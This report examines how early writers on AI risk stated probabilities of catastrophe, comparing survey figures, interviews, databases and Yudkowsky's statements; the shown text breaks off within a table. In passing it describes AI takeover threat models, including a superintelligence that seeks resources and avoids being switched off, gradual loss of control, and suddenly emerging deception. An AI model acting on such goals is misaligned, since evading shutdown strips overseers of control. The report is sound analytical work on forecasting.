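# How early AI risk writers' published probabilities of catastrophe have changed over time

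## What is being tracked, and who counts as an early writer?

Since the 1990s, a small group of philosophers, computer scientists, economists and bloggers has argued that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently worse off. Some have put a percentage on the danger in books, surveys, interviews and forum posts. For years few people outside the field paid attention, but politicians and journalists now quote these percentages, often calling them p(doom). That informal term doesn't specify what counts as doom or by when it would happen. A more neutral term is catastrophe probability, which means any number a person states for the chance that AI causes an extremely bad outcome for humanity.

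Several people who gave early probabilities of AI catastrophe have since given new ones. It is hard to tell whether they changed their minds, because they may have been answering a different question each time.

### A probability for something that has never happened

Most familiar probabilities are based on counts of past events. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accident records of similar drivers, and next year's accidents show whether the price was about right. Catastrophe from AI has no such record. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* that if a probability is only a frequency, then a coin tossed exactly once has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin.

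The usual solution is to treat the probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined this in terms of betting. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance would consider ten cents a fair price. Anyone who won a bet on catastrophe would have trouble collecting, but later philosophers define degree of belief by the odds a person considers fair, whether or not they ever bet.

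Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who brought the phrase "existential risk" into use, meant probability in this sense from the start. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Ignition turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk at the time, because people who did not yet know this had to give ignition some probability.

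A forecaster is well calibrated when the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking that takes many forecasts, and a single outcome shows almost nothing. If no catastrophe happens, the person who said 10% and the person who said 60% can both say they allowed for that outcome. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Carl Sagan remarked that nobody can test apocalyptic predictions by experiment, "at least not more than once", as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) quote him in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...*, a review of how researchers estimate such risks.

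A good forecasting record on other questions is limited evidence that someone's estimate of AI risk is accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly overstates the chance of very rare events. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on estimates of AI existential risk.

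The blogger Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), arguing that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25% and a percentage at least makes clear which. He concedes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about elections or rain. The two sides disagree more about policy than about what the numbers are. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic exercise, and for following one person's views over time, a number only has to match what that person believed, even if the belief was wrong.

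### Outcomes, machines and the worry itself

Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which is close to Bostrom's 2002 wording. A writer therefore cannot consistently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people die. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control scenario" for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This is broader than AI takeover, since a system can escape human control without gaining control over humanity's future.

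AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, though writers define it differently. The researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He says explicitly that this definition concerns motive and not competence, so an assistant who tries to buy what someone wants, but mistakenly buys apples instead of oranges, is still aligned. An early writer who expected researchers to solve alignment in this narrow sense could therefore still expect a catastrophe from error or misuse.

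In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one and leave human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) summarizes the argument for expecting a catastrophe as it stood when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In that argument, AI makes a sudden jump to a goal-directed system able to dominate everyone else. Such a system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Building it therefore ends in existential catastrophe unless its designers are very careful. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. Some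 early writers rejected parts of this argument. Christiano thought a sudden jump unlikely, and described how people might instead lose control gradually as they handed more of society's work to systems trained on poor stand-ins for what they wanted.

### Who is in, and where the baseline ends

An early writer is anyone who publicly stated a view on catastrophe from AI before January 2020, whichever side they took. This excludes everyone who took up the subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, however eminent.

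This report mainly follows fourteen people. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Toby Ord and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong also worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build superintelligence safely, and the institute later turned from building it to studying its dangers. Nate Soares went on to lead MIRI and made the public case for alignment research in a talk at Google, which later became a forum post called *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Buck Shlegeris also worked at MIRI. Christiano was at OpenAI. Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Andrew Critch did research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

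Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a project that surveys and interviews people about the future of AI. In 2019 its interviewers asked the economist Robin Hanson, among others, whether work to reduce the risk from advanced AI was worth significant effort. Hanson is on the list because he has long been sceptical of the standard argument for AI risk. Scott Alexander has blogged about AI risk for years.

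The last of the fourteen is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. According to TIME, Legg estimated in 2011 that human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. That estimate doesn't count as a catastrophe probability, because it is about when AGI might arrive, not whether it would go badly.

The cut-off for numbers is later than the one for people. Estimates up to the end of 2020 count as baseline statements, and those from 2021 on count as later statements. This is mostly because a cut-off in January 2020 would classify work that took stock of the 2010s as later. Ord's book *The Precipice*, which contains some of the most quoted estimates, came out in March 2020 but drew on thinking Ord had done in the years before. A month later, the researcher Michael Aird posted the *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), an attempt to collect all such estimates in one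 place. Aird was responding to people's repeated citation of one informal survey from 2008, and expected them to rely on Ord's figures in the same way for another dozen years.

The cut-off also fits the technology fairly well. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, and Burden and colleagues count models of that kind as the first to come near a general-purpose system. But anyone writing in December 2020 had already had half a year to think about GPT-3, so a few baseline numbers may reflect it.

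### What to write down about each number

When a reader of the database asked for forecasts that were easier to compare, Aird replied that the more basic problem was that the predictions are often "not even very clear in what they're about". For example, one anonymous alignment researcher gave two very different figures that could each be quoted as their probability of catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, they gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment by the same year.

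Sometimes readers can't tell which outcome a figure refers to. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* searched the interview transcript and still could not tell whether Shah's 90% concerned only extinction caused by AI systems working against humans, or other bad outcomes too. Some remarks contain no number. When a reader sent Aird a quotation from the physicist Frank Tipler that could be read to mean that humanity will probably not survive the century, Aird entered the quotation and left the estimate column blank.

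Recording nine facts about a statement is enough to prevent most of these confusions. The table gives those facts for an example in which a podcast host questions a fictional researcher, Mara Lind.

| Fact to record | Entry for the invented statement |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Mara Lind, machine learning researcher |
| Date | 12 March 2019 (recording; the episode came out in April) |
| Exact words | "If we actually build it, I don't know, maybe 20%." |
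| Question asked | "How worried are you that this ends badly?" |
| Outcome | Unclear. "Ends badly" is the host's phrase and could mean extinction, AI takeover or something milder |
| Condition | That someone builds "it", which in context is AGI |
| Time horizon | None |
| Source type | Speech, from the podcast's own transcript |
| Hedges | "I don't know", "maybe" |

A bare "Lind: 20%" keeps at most two of the nine entries. Suppose that in 2026 Lind writes that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century. Her views may not have changed, even though this is half her 2019 figure. The 2019 figure is the probability of a bad outcome if someone builds AGI, while the new one is unconditional and so already includes her doubts about AGI arriving. Say she has thought all along that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that any catastrophe would follow before the century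 ends. Then her 20% becomes an unconditional 16%, leaving aside disasters from lesser AI. If she also thinks that five in eight of those catastrophes would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 10%. Only a matched pair, meaning an old and a new number about the same outcome, condition and period (or a pair that can be converted to the same), can show that she changed her mind.

### Why anyone compares the old numbers with the new

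The early writers took positions on AI risk when advanced AI was still hypothetical. They have since seen real systems built, and people on all sides of the debate want to know whether that has made the writers more or less worried.

In principle, a change in a writer's probability can be used to calculate how strongly they think what they learned points to catastrophe. On the standard account of degrees of belief, a person who learns something new should move to the probability they would earlier have given if asked to suppose it was true. Their new odds of catastrophe then equal their old odds multiplied by how strongly they would have expected the news if catastrophe is coming, divided by how strongly they would have expected it if catastrophe isn't coming. A writer who goes from 10% to 20% has moved from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 4, and so is treating everything learned in between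 as 2.25 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

A writer whose published probability hasn't changed may be ignoring the evidence, or may have expected roughly what happened and so had little to learn from it.

Two early writers could also watch the same decade of AI progress and reasonably change their estimates in opposite directions. In criticising the standard argument, the researcher Ben Garfinkel said that if AI improves gradually, developers have time to notice and correct bad behaviour in weaker systems, and that a system that understands instructions well is partway to doing what people mean. But Burden and colleagues say that the ability to deceive could improve suddenly even while everything else improves slowly.

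Some observers doubt that evidence changes these numbers much. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters mostly keep the views they held when they entered the field. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid participants for persuading one another, gives them some support. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that few minds changed. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biology and nuclear weapons, which seems to reflect temperament more than a judgment about AI. But the tournament lasted months, while the early writers have had years and far more new evidence to consider than an opponent's arguments.

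People who work on AI risk have an incentive to find the evidence strong, as AI Impacts acknowledges about its own interviewees in *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. Comparing each person's estimates with their own earlier ones reduces this problem. If the bias stays about the same from year to year, it distorts the level of the estimates more than the direction of change. The comparison helps less with pressures that grow over time, such as a reputation built on one answer or the influence of other people's published figures.

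## What numbers were published up to 2020?

The earliest probabilities are about whether humanity or its civilisation will survive, and none separates AI from nuclear war, disease or other causes.

### Survival odds from before 2008

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie called humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". Aird (2020) entered this in a spreadsheet of extinction risk estimates as a risk of 30% or more. That conversion is fair, since Leslie gave 70% as the highest the chance of survival might be, but it loses his optimistic tone. A 30% risk over five centuries is about 7% per century if spread evenly.

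Leslie was one of several people who developed the doomsday argument, which uses our place in human history to estimate how long humanity has left. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simple version in 1993. It assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's lifespan, which gives a 2.5% chance that we are living in the last fortieth of it. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and if those years make up at least thirty-nine fortieths of the total, at most about 5,100 years remain. Without using any facts about computers, bombs or viruses, Gott's method therefore gives humanity a 2.5% chance of ending within about 5,100 years.

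Beard, Rowe and Fox point out that other versions of the argument give very different answers, including a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century. They rate the method very low for rigour, but think it can supply a starting guess to revise in light of evidence, which is how Leslie used it.

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the odds of our present civilisation lasting until the end of the century were "no better than fifty-fifty". This is more pessimistic than Leslie's estimate, but it concerns a milder outcome, because a civilisation can collapse and leave survivors who might rebuild. Rees was also considering many dangers together, and the American edition's subtitle lists "Terror, Error, and Environmental Disaster". His 50% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction by AI. Bostrom's 2002 figure of at least 25% also covers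 all existential risks.

Some of these numbers weren't forecasts in the ordinary sense. Beard and colleagues describe Rees's as an opinion given without clear reasoning, as part of a scientist's warning. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change used a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. Stern needed a figure to help decide how much to discount benefits to future people because they might not exist. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, say he chose a figure readers wouldn't think too low. Aird left it out of the spreadsheet because Stern hadn't meant it as an estimate.

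### The Oxford survey of 2008

The oldest figure for AI alone in these collections dates from July 2008, when the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Participants answered an informal survey, giving their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answer to each question. The table gives a selection.

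| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

The participants' median estimates for AI were the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. They thought a natural pandemic was much more likely than AI to kill a million people and equally likely to kill a billion, but only a hundredth as likely to kill everyone. Each median comes from a separate question, so the medians needn't describe any one person's view, but the participants seem to have believed that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone else too.

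AI was also not yet the clear leader among the dangers. It tied with nanotechnology weapons, and all wars together came just behind.

People often quote the 5% and 19% figures without mentioning how few people answered. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report the number of respondents, but Beard and colleagues put it at 13 in an appendix. If all 13 answered a question, its median is the seventh answer in order, so one or two different guests at the conference could have changed the median.

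The guests were not a random sample either. They had chosen to spend several days in July discussing global catastrophes, and on the first full day they could hear Yudkowsky lecture on how to think about them. Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, though they noted that some blanks might have meant zero. If so, the medians are too high. They also warned of "unpacking bias", people's tendency to give a larger total when someone spells out its parts. The median extinction risks for the survey's eight listed causes add up to about 17%, leaving out nuclear war, which the figure for all wars already includes. That leaves only about two percentage points of the 19% for dangers not on the list, though medians don't have to add up to the median for the total.

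Biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, quoted in Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates*, complained that nobody had calibrated the survey's respondents first, for example with practice questions to test for overconfidence, but they still used its pandemic figures. Aird, who believed the survey had contributed to their own career change, guessed that most readers of the Effective Altruism Forum had seen its estimates.

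The answers are anonymous, which is the worst problem for tracking changes of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each one as a grey dot without a name. The 5% is not Bostrom's or Sandberg's own estimate, and nobody can compare it with what the same 13 people think now.

### Alexander Kruel's emails

Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, started writing to AI researchers in 2011 to find out what academics thought about risks from AI and to make more of them aware of the subject. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 37 experts took part and the interviews probably ended in 2012. Gyrodiot (2020) writes in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* that Kruel published the interviews until 2013.

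This group was different from the one in Oxford. It included Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Shane Legg also took part, and people have since quoted his answer in several ways. AI Impacts sorted 27 of the participants by field and counted ten who worked on AGI, thirteen other AI researchers, one futurist and three who fit none of these categories.

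Kruel put the same list of questions to several people at a time and revised it between rounds. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he used an early version, which included a question about the probability of "human extinction as a result of badly done AI", with no time limit. A note explained that "badly done" meant an AGI that could modify itself and had not been proved safe.

Readers on LessWrong didn't like the questions much. One thought the questions would make Kruel look uninformed and might leave researchers less open to serious arguments about AI risk. Another thought a question about funding was loaded, because it had one answer for spending less on AI risk and three for spending more. Kruel twice asked the forum for help with the wording and changed it both times, and later maintained there that the questions were neutral.

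The final version of the question, on the page LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, is about extinction "within 100 years as a result of AI capable of self-modification". It omits the phrase "badly done" and adds a time limit, and both changes could affect the answer. A researcher could read "badly done" as "incompetently made" and think of a different kind of accident, as the computer scientist Peter Bentley did when he replied that the only danger was from AI so stupid that it killed us by accident. A person can also consistently give extinction a low probability within a century and a much higher one with no time limit.

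According to AI Impacts' summary of the series, most of the experts seem to have found extinction by AI implausible, and the sample of answers it published supports this. Brandon Rohrer gave less than 1%, Peter Gacs said "near 1%", and Tim Finin wrote ".001". Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea "ludicrous". Hector Levesque and Pei Wang gave no number. Levesque said the probability was low, and Wang doubted that it made sense to talk of probability here.

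The experts who gave low figures mostly expected AGI within a lifetime but didn't expect it to kill everyone. Kruel also asked them when AI would be about as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no disaster halted progress. Among the twenty who answered in full, the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070.

Nilsson gave a 50% chance that machines could do about 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance by 2100. Nilsson thought that machines which reached that level would be 90% likely to improve themselves to far beyond human level within five years. But Nilsson put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.01% "during the current century", and added, "Beyond that, who knows?" Several LessWrong readers couldn't see how these estimates were consistent. One suggested that Nilsson had in mind machines built to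 do jobs, which would try to fill orders for paperclips rather than maximise the number of paperclips in existence.

It is also unclear whether Nilsson's estimate assumed Kruel's condition, that somebody builds a self-modifying AI without proof that it is safe, or was an overall chance for the century. If the condition roughly means that human-level AI arrives, and Nilsson was 90% confident of that by 2100, the two readings differ by only about a tenth.

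Michael Dyer's reply shows that a low number for extinction doesn't imply a low number for every bad outcome. Dyer called the loss of human dominance "a foregone conclusion" and gave it 100%. Whether humans died out would then depend on whether their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. By the definitions used here, Dyer was certain of an AI takeover but gave no figure for extinction. Counting him among the experts who put no high number on extinction is accurate, but it gives readers a poor idea of what he expected.

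It is hard to judge how well these 37 people represent their field. Kruel wrote to far more researchers than replied. The first he contacted, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, never answered, and another said that an employer's rules forbade taking part. People who thought the question silly may have ignored the email, or they may have been especially eager to reply and say so. Kruel's emails also listed everyone who had already taken part, so later experts could look up the earlier answers. The series is still valuable because it links each number to a named person. A second number from the same people would be useful, although Nilsson died in 2019.

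### Larger surveys and a few conversations

Vincent Müller and Bostrom later surveyed about 550 people, mostly participants in AI conferences and members of the Greek AI association, and 170 replied. They asked people to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave the worst outcome 18%. In the 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 352 machine learning researchers answered a similar question, and the median for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%.

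The 18% is a mean, so a few very high answers can pull it up, unlike the 5%, which is a median. Neither is comparable with the 5% from Oxford, because the Oxford survey didn't ask people to assume that advanced AI would arrive. Beard and colleagues warn that trying to get a comparable figure by multiplying the median chance that AI arrives by the median chance of catastrophe if it does can go badly wrong. For example, suppose three respondents put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 1%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 1%, 50% and 90% respectively. Their overall chances of extinction are 0.9%, 25% and 0.9%, so the median is 0.9%. But the median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying those gives 25%.

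Bostrom and Grace are both early writers, but the numbers from their surveys are the respondents' estimates and are not evidence of what Bostrom or Grace believed.

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Gleave, Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis because all five were relatively hopeful that people would develop advanced AI safely, and it wanted to know why. Some worked on AI safety and some, like Davis, did not. The interviewers started with the broad question of whether reducing the risk was worth significant effort, then let the interviewees guide the conversations, which also covered how soon AGI might come and whether existing methods could produce it.

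The interviews were good for collecting reasons but collected numbers haphazardly, because nobody had to answer a fixed question about catastrophe. Shah's interviewer, for instance, began with AI risk in general, but Shah spoke about a narrower kind, in which AI systems pursue goals that aren't ours. Christiano offered a figure of about 10%, but described it as "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again. Readers can at least see from the transcripts what a speaker was talking about when a number came up, which they can't see from a column of survey medians.

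### How two collections made a record out of this

Until about 2018, nobody had gathered the numbers systematically. Rowe and Beard began with three lists: a set of resources on existential risk compiled by the security expert Bruce Schneier, the bibliography of a 2015 report on global risks by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and an early version of a semi-automated database of relevant publications. They then followed up citations and asked colleagues. With James Fox, they expanded the work into Beard and colleagues' review, which was published online in December 2019 and covers 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Every source on AI in the review relied on subjective opinion, whereas researchers studying asteroids or volcanoes could count past events.

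The 2018 version has four entries for AI. Three are the surveys by Sandberg and Bostrom, by Müller and Bostrom, and by Grace and colleagues. The fourth is Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of a 0–10% chance that AI causes extinction, or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, within a hundred years. It came from a literature review and two workshops. So a fairly thorough search of published research found no individual's own probability of catastrophe from AI. The early writers had mostly given their numbers in interviews and forum threads, where such a search was unlikely to find them.

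Aird's database filled that gap in April 2020. It took many entries from Beard and colleagues' appendix and added more from podcasts, forum comments and a YouTube video. One column shows whether Aird had properly read each original source, and the entry is "No" for both Leslie and Rees. Aird had been posting on the Effective Altruism Forum for less than four months, and later thought it "kind of crazy" that nobody had made such a list before, given how simple it was.

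Copying from list to list has introduced a few errors. Beard and colleagues wrote in their appendix that the 2008 survey gave no time frame. Aird suspected this was wrong, and it is, because Sandberg and Bostrom state in their first paragraph that the question was about disasters before 2100. Rowe and Beard list Müller and Bostrom's 18% as a chance of extinction, but the survey option was existential catastrophe, which is broader.

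The most important of Aird's several warnings about the database is that the estimates aren't independent. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Many of the estimators had talked to each other and had probably seen each other's figures. Some of the connections are documented. Pamlin and Armstrong's sources for their AI estimate included the 2008 Oxford survey and a blog post by Kruel. James Fodor published a figure of 0.05% in 2020 mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord's much higher one.

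Aird's second warning was that people who estimate existential risks usually worry about them, and so are probably more pessimistic than average. This clearly fits the Oxford conference. It fits Kruel's experts much less well, and AI Impacts chose its 2019 interviewees because they were relatively optimistic. An average of every estimate in the database would therefore mostly reflect who collected the estimates and whom they chose to ask.

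Aird also cautioned that many estimates were "little more than quick guesses", and that there was little evidence that anyone could forecast well this far ahead. Aird worried that readers would be swayed too much by the few numbers they had seen, and hoped that showing a wide range of estimates would reduce the influence of any single one. The post opened with a blank copy of the spreadsheet so that people could write down their own probabilities before looking at anyone else's.

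As of 20 May 2020, the main sheet of Aird's database had nine entries for AI. Two were survey results and one was Pamlin and Armstrong's joint range. The other six were individuals' own figures, and five of those, from Christiano, Shah, Ord, Shlegeris and Fodor, dated from 2019 or 2020. The sixth was a remark Armstrong made in a 2014 interview. For most of the people in the database, then, the baseline is a single number from shortly before GPT-3, and we can't tell from it what they thought when they first took up the subject.

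The table lists the main baseline entries and marks those that are numerical, cover AI alone, and are a single early writer's own estimate. Outside Kruel's interviews, only five entries meet all three criteria.

| Date and source | Figure | Outcome and period | Numerical, AI alone, and one early writer's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, Leslie | 30% or more | Extinction within five centuries | No: all risks |
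| 2002, Bostrom | 25% or more | Existential catastrophe, no period | No: all risks |
| 2003, Rees | 50% or more | End of present civilisation by 2100 | No: all risks |
| 2006, Stern | 10% | Extinction by the end of the century | No: all risks |
| 2008, Oxford survey | 19% | Extinction before 2100 | No: all risks, group median |
| 2008, Oxford survey | 5% | Extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 | No: group median |
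| 2011–12, Nilsson | 0.01% | Extinction from AI this century | **Yes** |
| 2011–12, Rohrer, Finin and Gacs | About 1% or less | Extinction, if someone builds unsafe self-modifying AI | **Yes** |
| 2011–12, Dyer | 100% | Loss of human dominance to machines | **Yes** |
| 2011–12, Levesque | "Low" | Extinction from AI | No: no number |
| 2014, Müller and Bostrom | 18% | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI exists | No: group mean |
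| 2014, Armstrong | 33–50% | Humanity not surviving AI | **Yes** |
| 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong | 0–10% | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI within 100 years | No: joint range |
| 2017, Grace and colleagues | 5% | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI | No: group median |
| 2019, Christiano | About 10% | Value of the future lost through failure to align AI | **Yes** |
| 2019, Shah | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | **Yes** |
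| 2020, Ord | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | **Yes** |
| 2020, Shlegeris | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, no period | **Yes** |

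## What have Yudkowsky and Soares said, and did they give numbers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the early writers most closely associated with near-certain doom, but neither has an entry for AI in Aird's 2020 database. Yudkowsky has mostly refused to give probabilities, and most of the percentages people now quote for him are someone else's guesses. Soares published a probability in 2021, just after the baseline period.

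### Nanotechnology before AI

Yudkowsky's first published fear was of nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and predicted the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". He thought civilisation would keep changing until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. Ben Garfinkel quotes the essay at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and believes this race was a large part of the reason for founding MIRI.

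The passages Garfinkel quotes don't give a probability of extinction by 2010. The date was a guess about when nanotechnology would arrive, and the near-certainty was about what people would do with it. A Guardian reviewer later conflated the two in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), writing that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Yudkowsky also hoped for a rescue at about that time. In 2001 he guessed that his own small team would build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

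In the early 2000s Yudkowsky came to see AI itself as the main danger. His plans for building AGI had not accounted for how difficult and important alignment would be, and he later disowned his work from before 2003. The 1999 essay is therefore not useful as an early, low estimate of AI risk, because he saw AI as the way to avoid a different danger and had not yet taken the alignment problem seriously.

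### A policy against inventing numbers

In 2008 Yudkowsky published *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, an essay on why he often declined to put numbers on his beliefs. He accepted probability theory as the standard for good reasoning, but he objected to people turning a vague feeling into a percentage, calculating with it, and then trusting the result more than the original feeling. He thought numbers should come from a numerical method, and that without one people often reason better in words.

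Yudkowsky relaxed this in 2011, in an online argument with the science fiction writer Greg Egan. He wrote that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were "easily larger than 10%". He added that if someone could show the chance was under 1%, he would set AI aside until people had dealt with every more realistic danger.

This baseline number is in Yudkowsky's own words and is about AI alone, but it is only a lower limit. Someone who believed the probability was 11% or 90% could have written it. Yudkowsky was arguing about whether the danger was large enough to work on, so he only needed a figure well above 1%. He also gave no time limit.

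A post from August 2019 described a policy, then more than a decade old, against giving probabilities of doom. Yudkowsky has been almost as reluctant to say when AGI will arrive. In December 2021 he wrote that he feared "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions", but conceded that his behaviour suggested he expected AGI well before 2050. He has since also objected to people trading p(doom) figures, in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*.

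One reader defended Yudkowsky's silence about dates by comparing the situation to being forced to play Russian roulette once a year with an unknown number of bullets. A player would do better to look for a way out of the game than to estimate the year of their death. That is a reasonable answer for someone deciding what to do, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether Yudkowsky's view has changed or how accurate his forecasts have been.

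### A number from memory

Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky recalls his credence in doom being "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s, before his best-known pessimistic essays. This fits the 2011 remark, since 50% is easily larger than 10%, but many other numbers would fit too.

A remembered probability is weaker evidence than one published at the time. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make Yudkowsky's 50% too high. Someone who believes they learned a hard lesson may instead exaggerate how far they have moved. A short phrase from memory also leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare it with other estimates, such as the exact outcome and whether the figure assumed that someone would build AGI.

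Such memories can be unreliable. In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic described Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018. In January 2026 the critic found the old comments, discovered that the account had got important details wrong, and added a note telling readers to treat it as "unreliable memory".

How much Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind depends heavily on the baseline. One reader guesses that he now gives doom a 95% chance. If that is right, his odds of doom have risen 19-fold if he started at 50%, or 171-fold if he started at 10%.

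### Near-certainty, with a condition

Yudkowsky explained his pessimism in a series of written conversations in late 2021. Most readers encountered it in "Death with Dignity", which he posted on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard to, so people should aim to improve its chances slightly and "die with dignity".

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by the log odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, doubling a very small chance adds about the same amount of dignity however small the chance was. He joked about a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0% to 0%. The zeros are rounded, so we can tell that he thought survival very unlikely, but not how unlikely.

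*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) comes closer to giving a number. Yudkowsky wrote that, with the techniques people actually had, it was too much to ask that an AGI not kill literally everyone "with probability roughly 1". The more natural reading is that an AGI built with those techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. He was not just complaining that nobody can guarantee safety, because he also said he would accept an AGI with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

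In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". This claim is conditional, so a reader could accept it and still think extinction unlikely if they expected governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids giving a single overall probability of catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the site, explains that one person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. If people mistake the second view for the first, they may give up on stopping a disaster that they could have prevented. The page favors giving several probabilities, each assuming a different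 response from society.

Yudkowsky was still making the conditional claim in 2026. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) summarises a discussion that January in which he maintained that if anyone builds "a black-box superintelligence, everyone dies". The wording differs slightly from the book's, but the claim is still about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, not how likely anyone is to build it.

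### Percentages that other people supplied

Yudkowsky seldom gives numbers, so other people have inferred them from his bets, his tone or what they have heard. The table lists some of these estimates. The AI Impacts entry is from *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list last updated in December 2023.

| Figure | Who supplied it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than two in three, by 2030 | Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster | A misreading of a bet from 2017 |
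| 40%, by 2030 | A LessWrong commenter | Bets on a prediction market |
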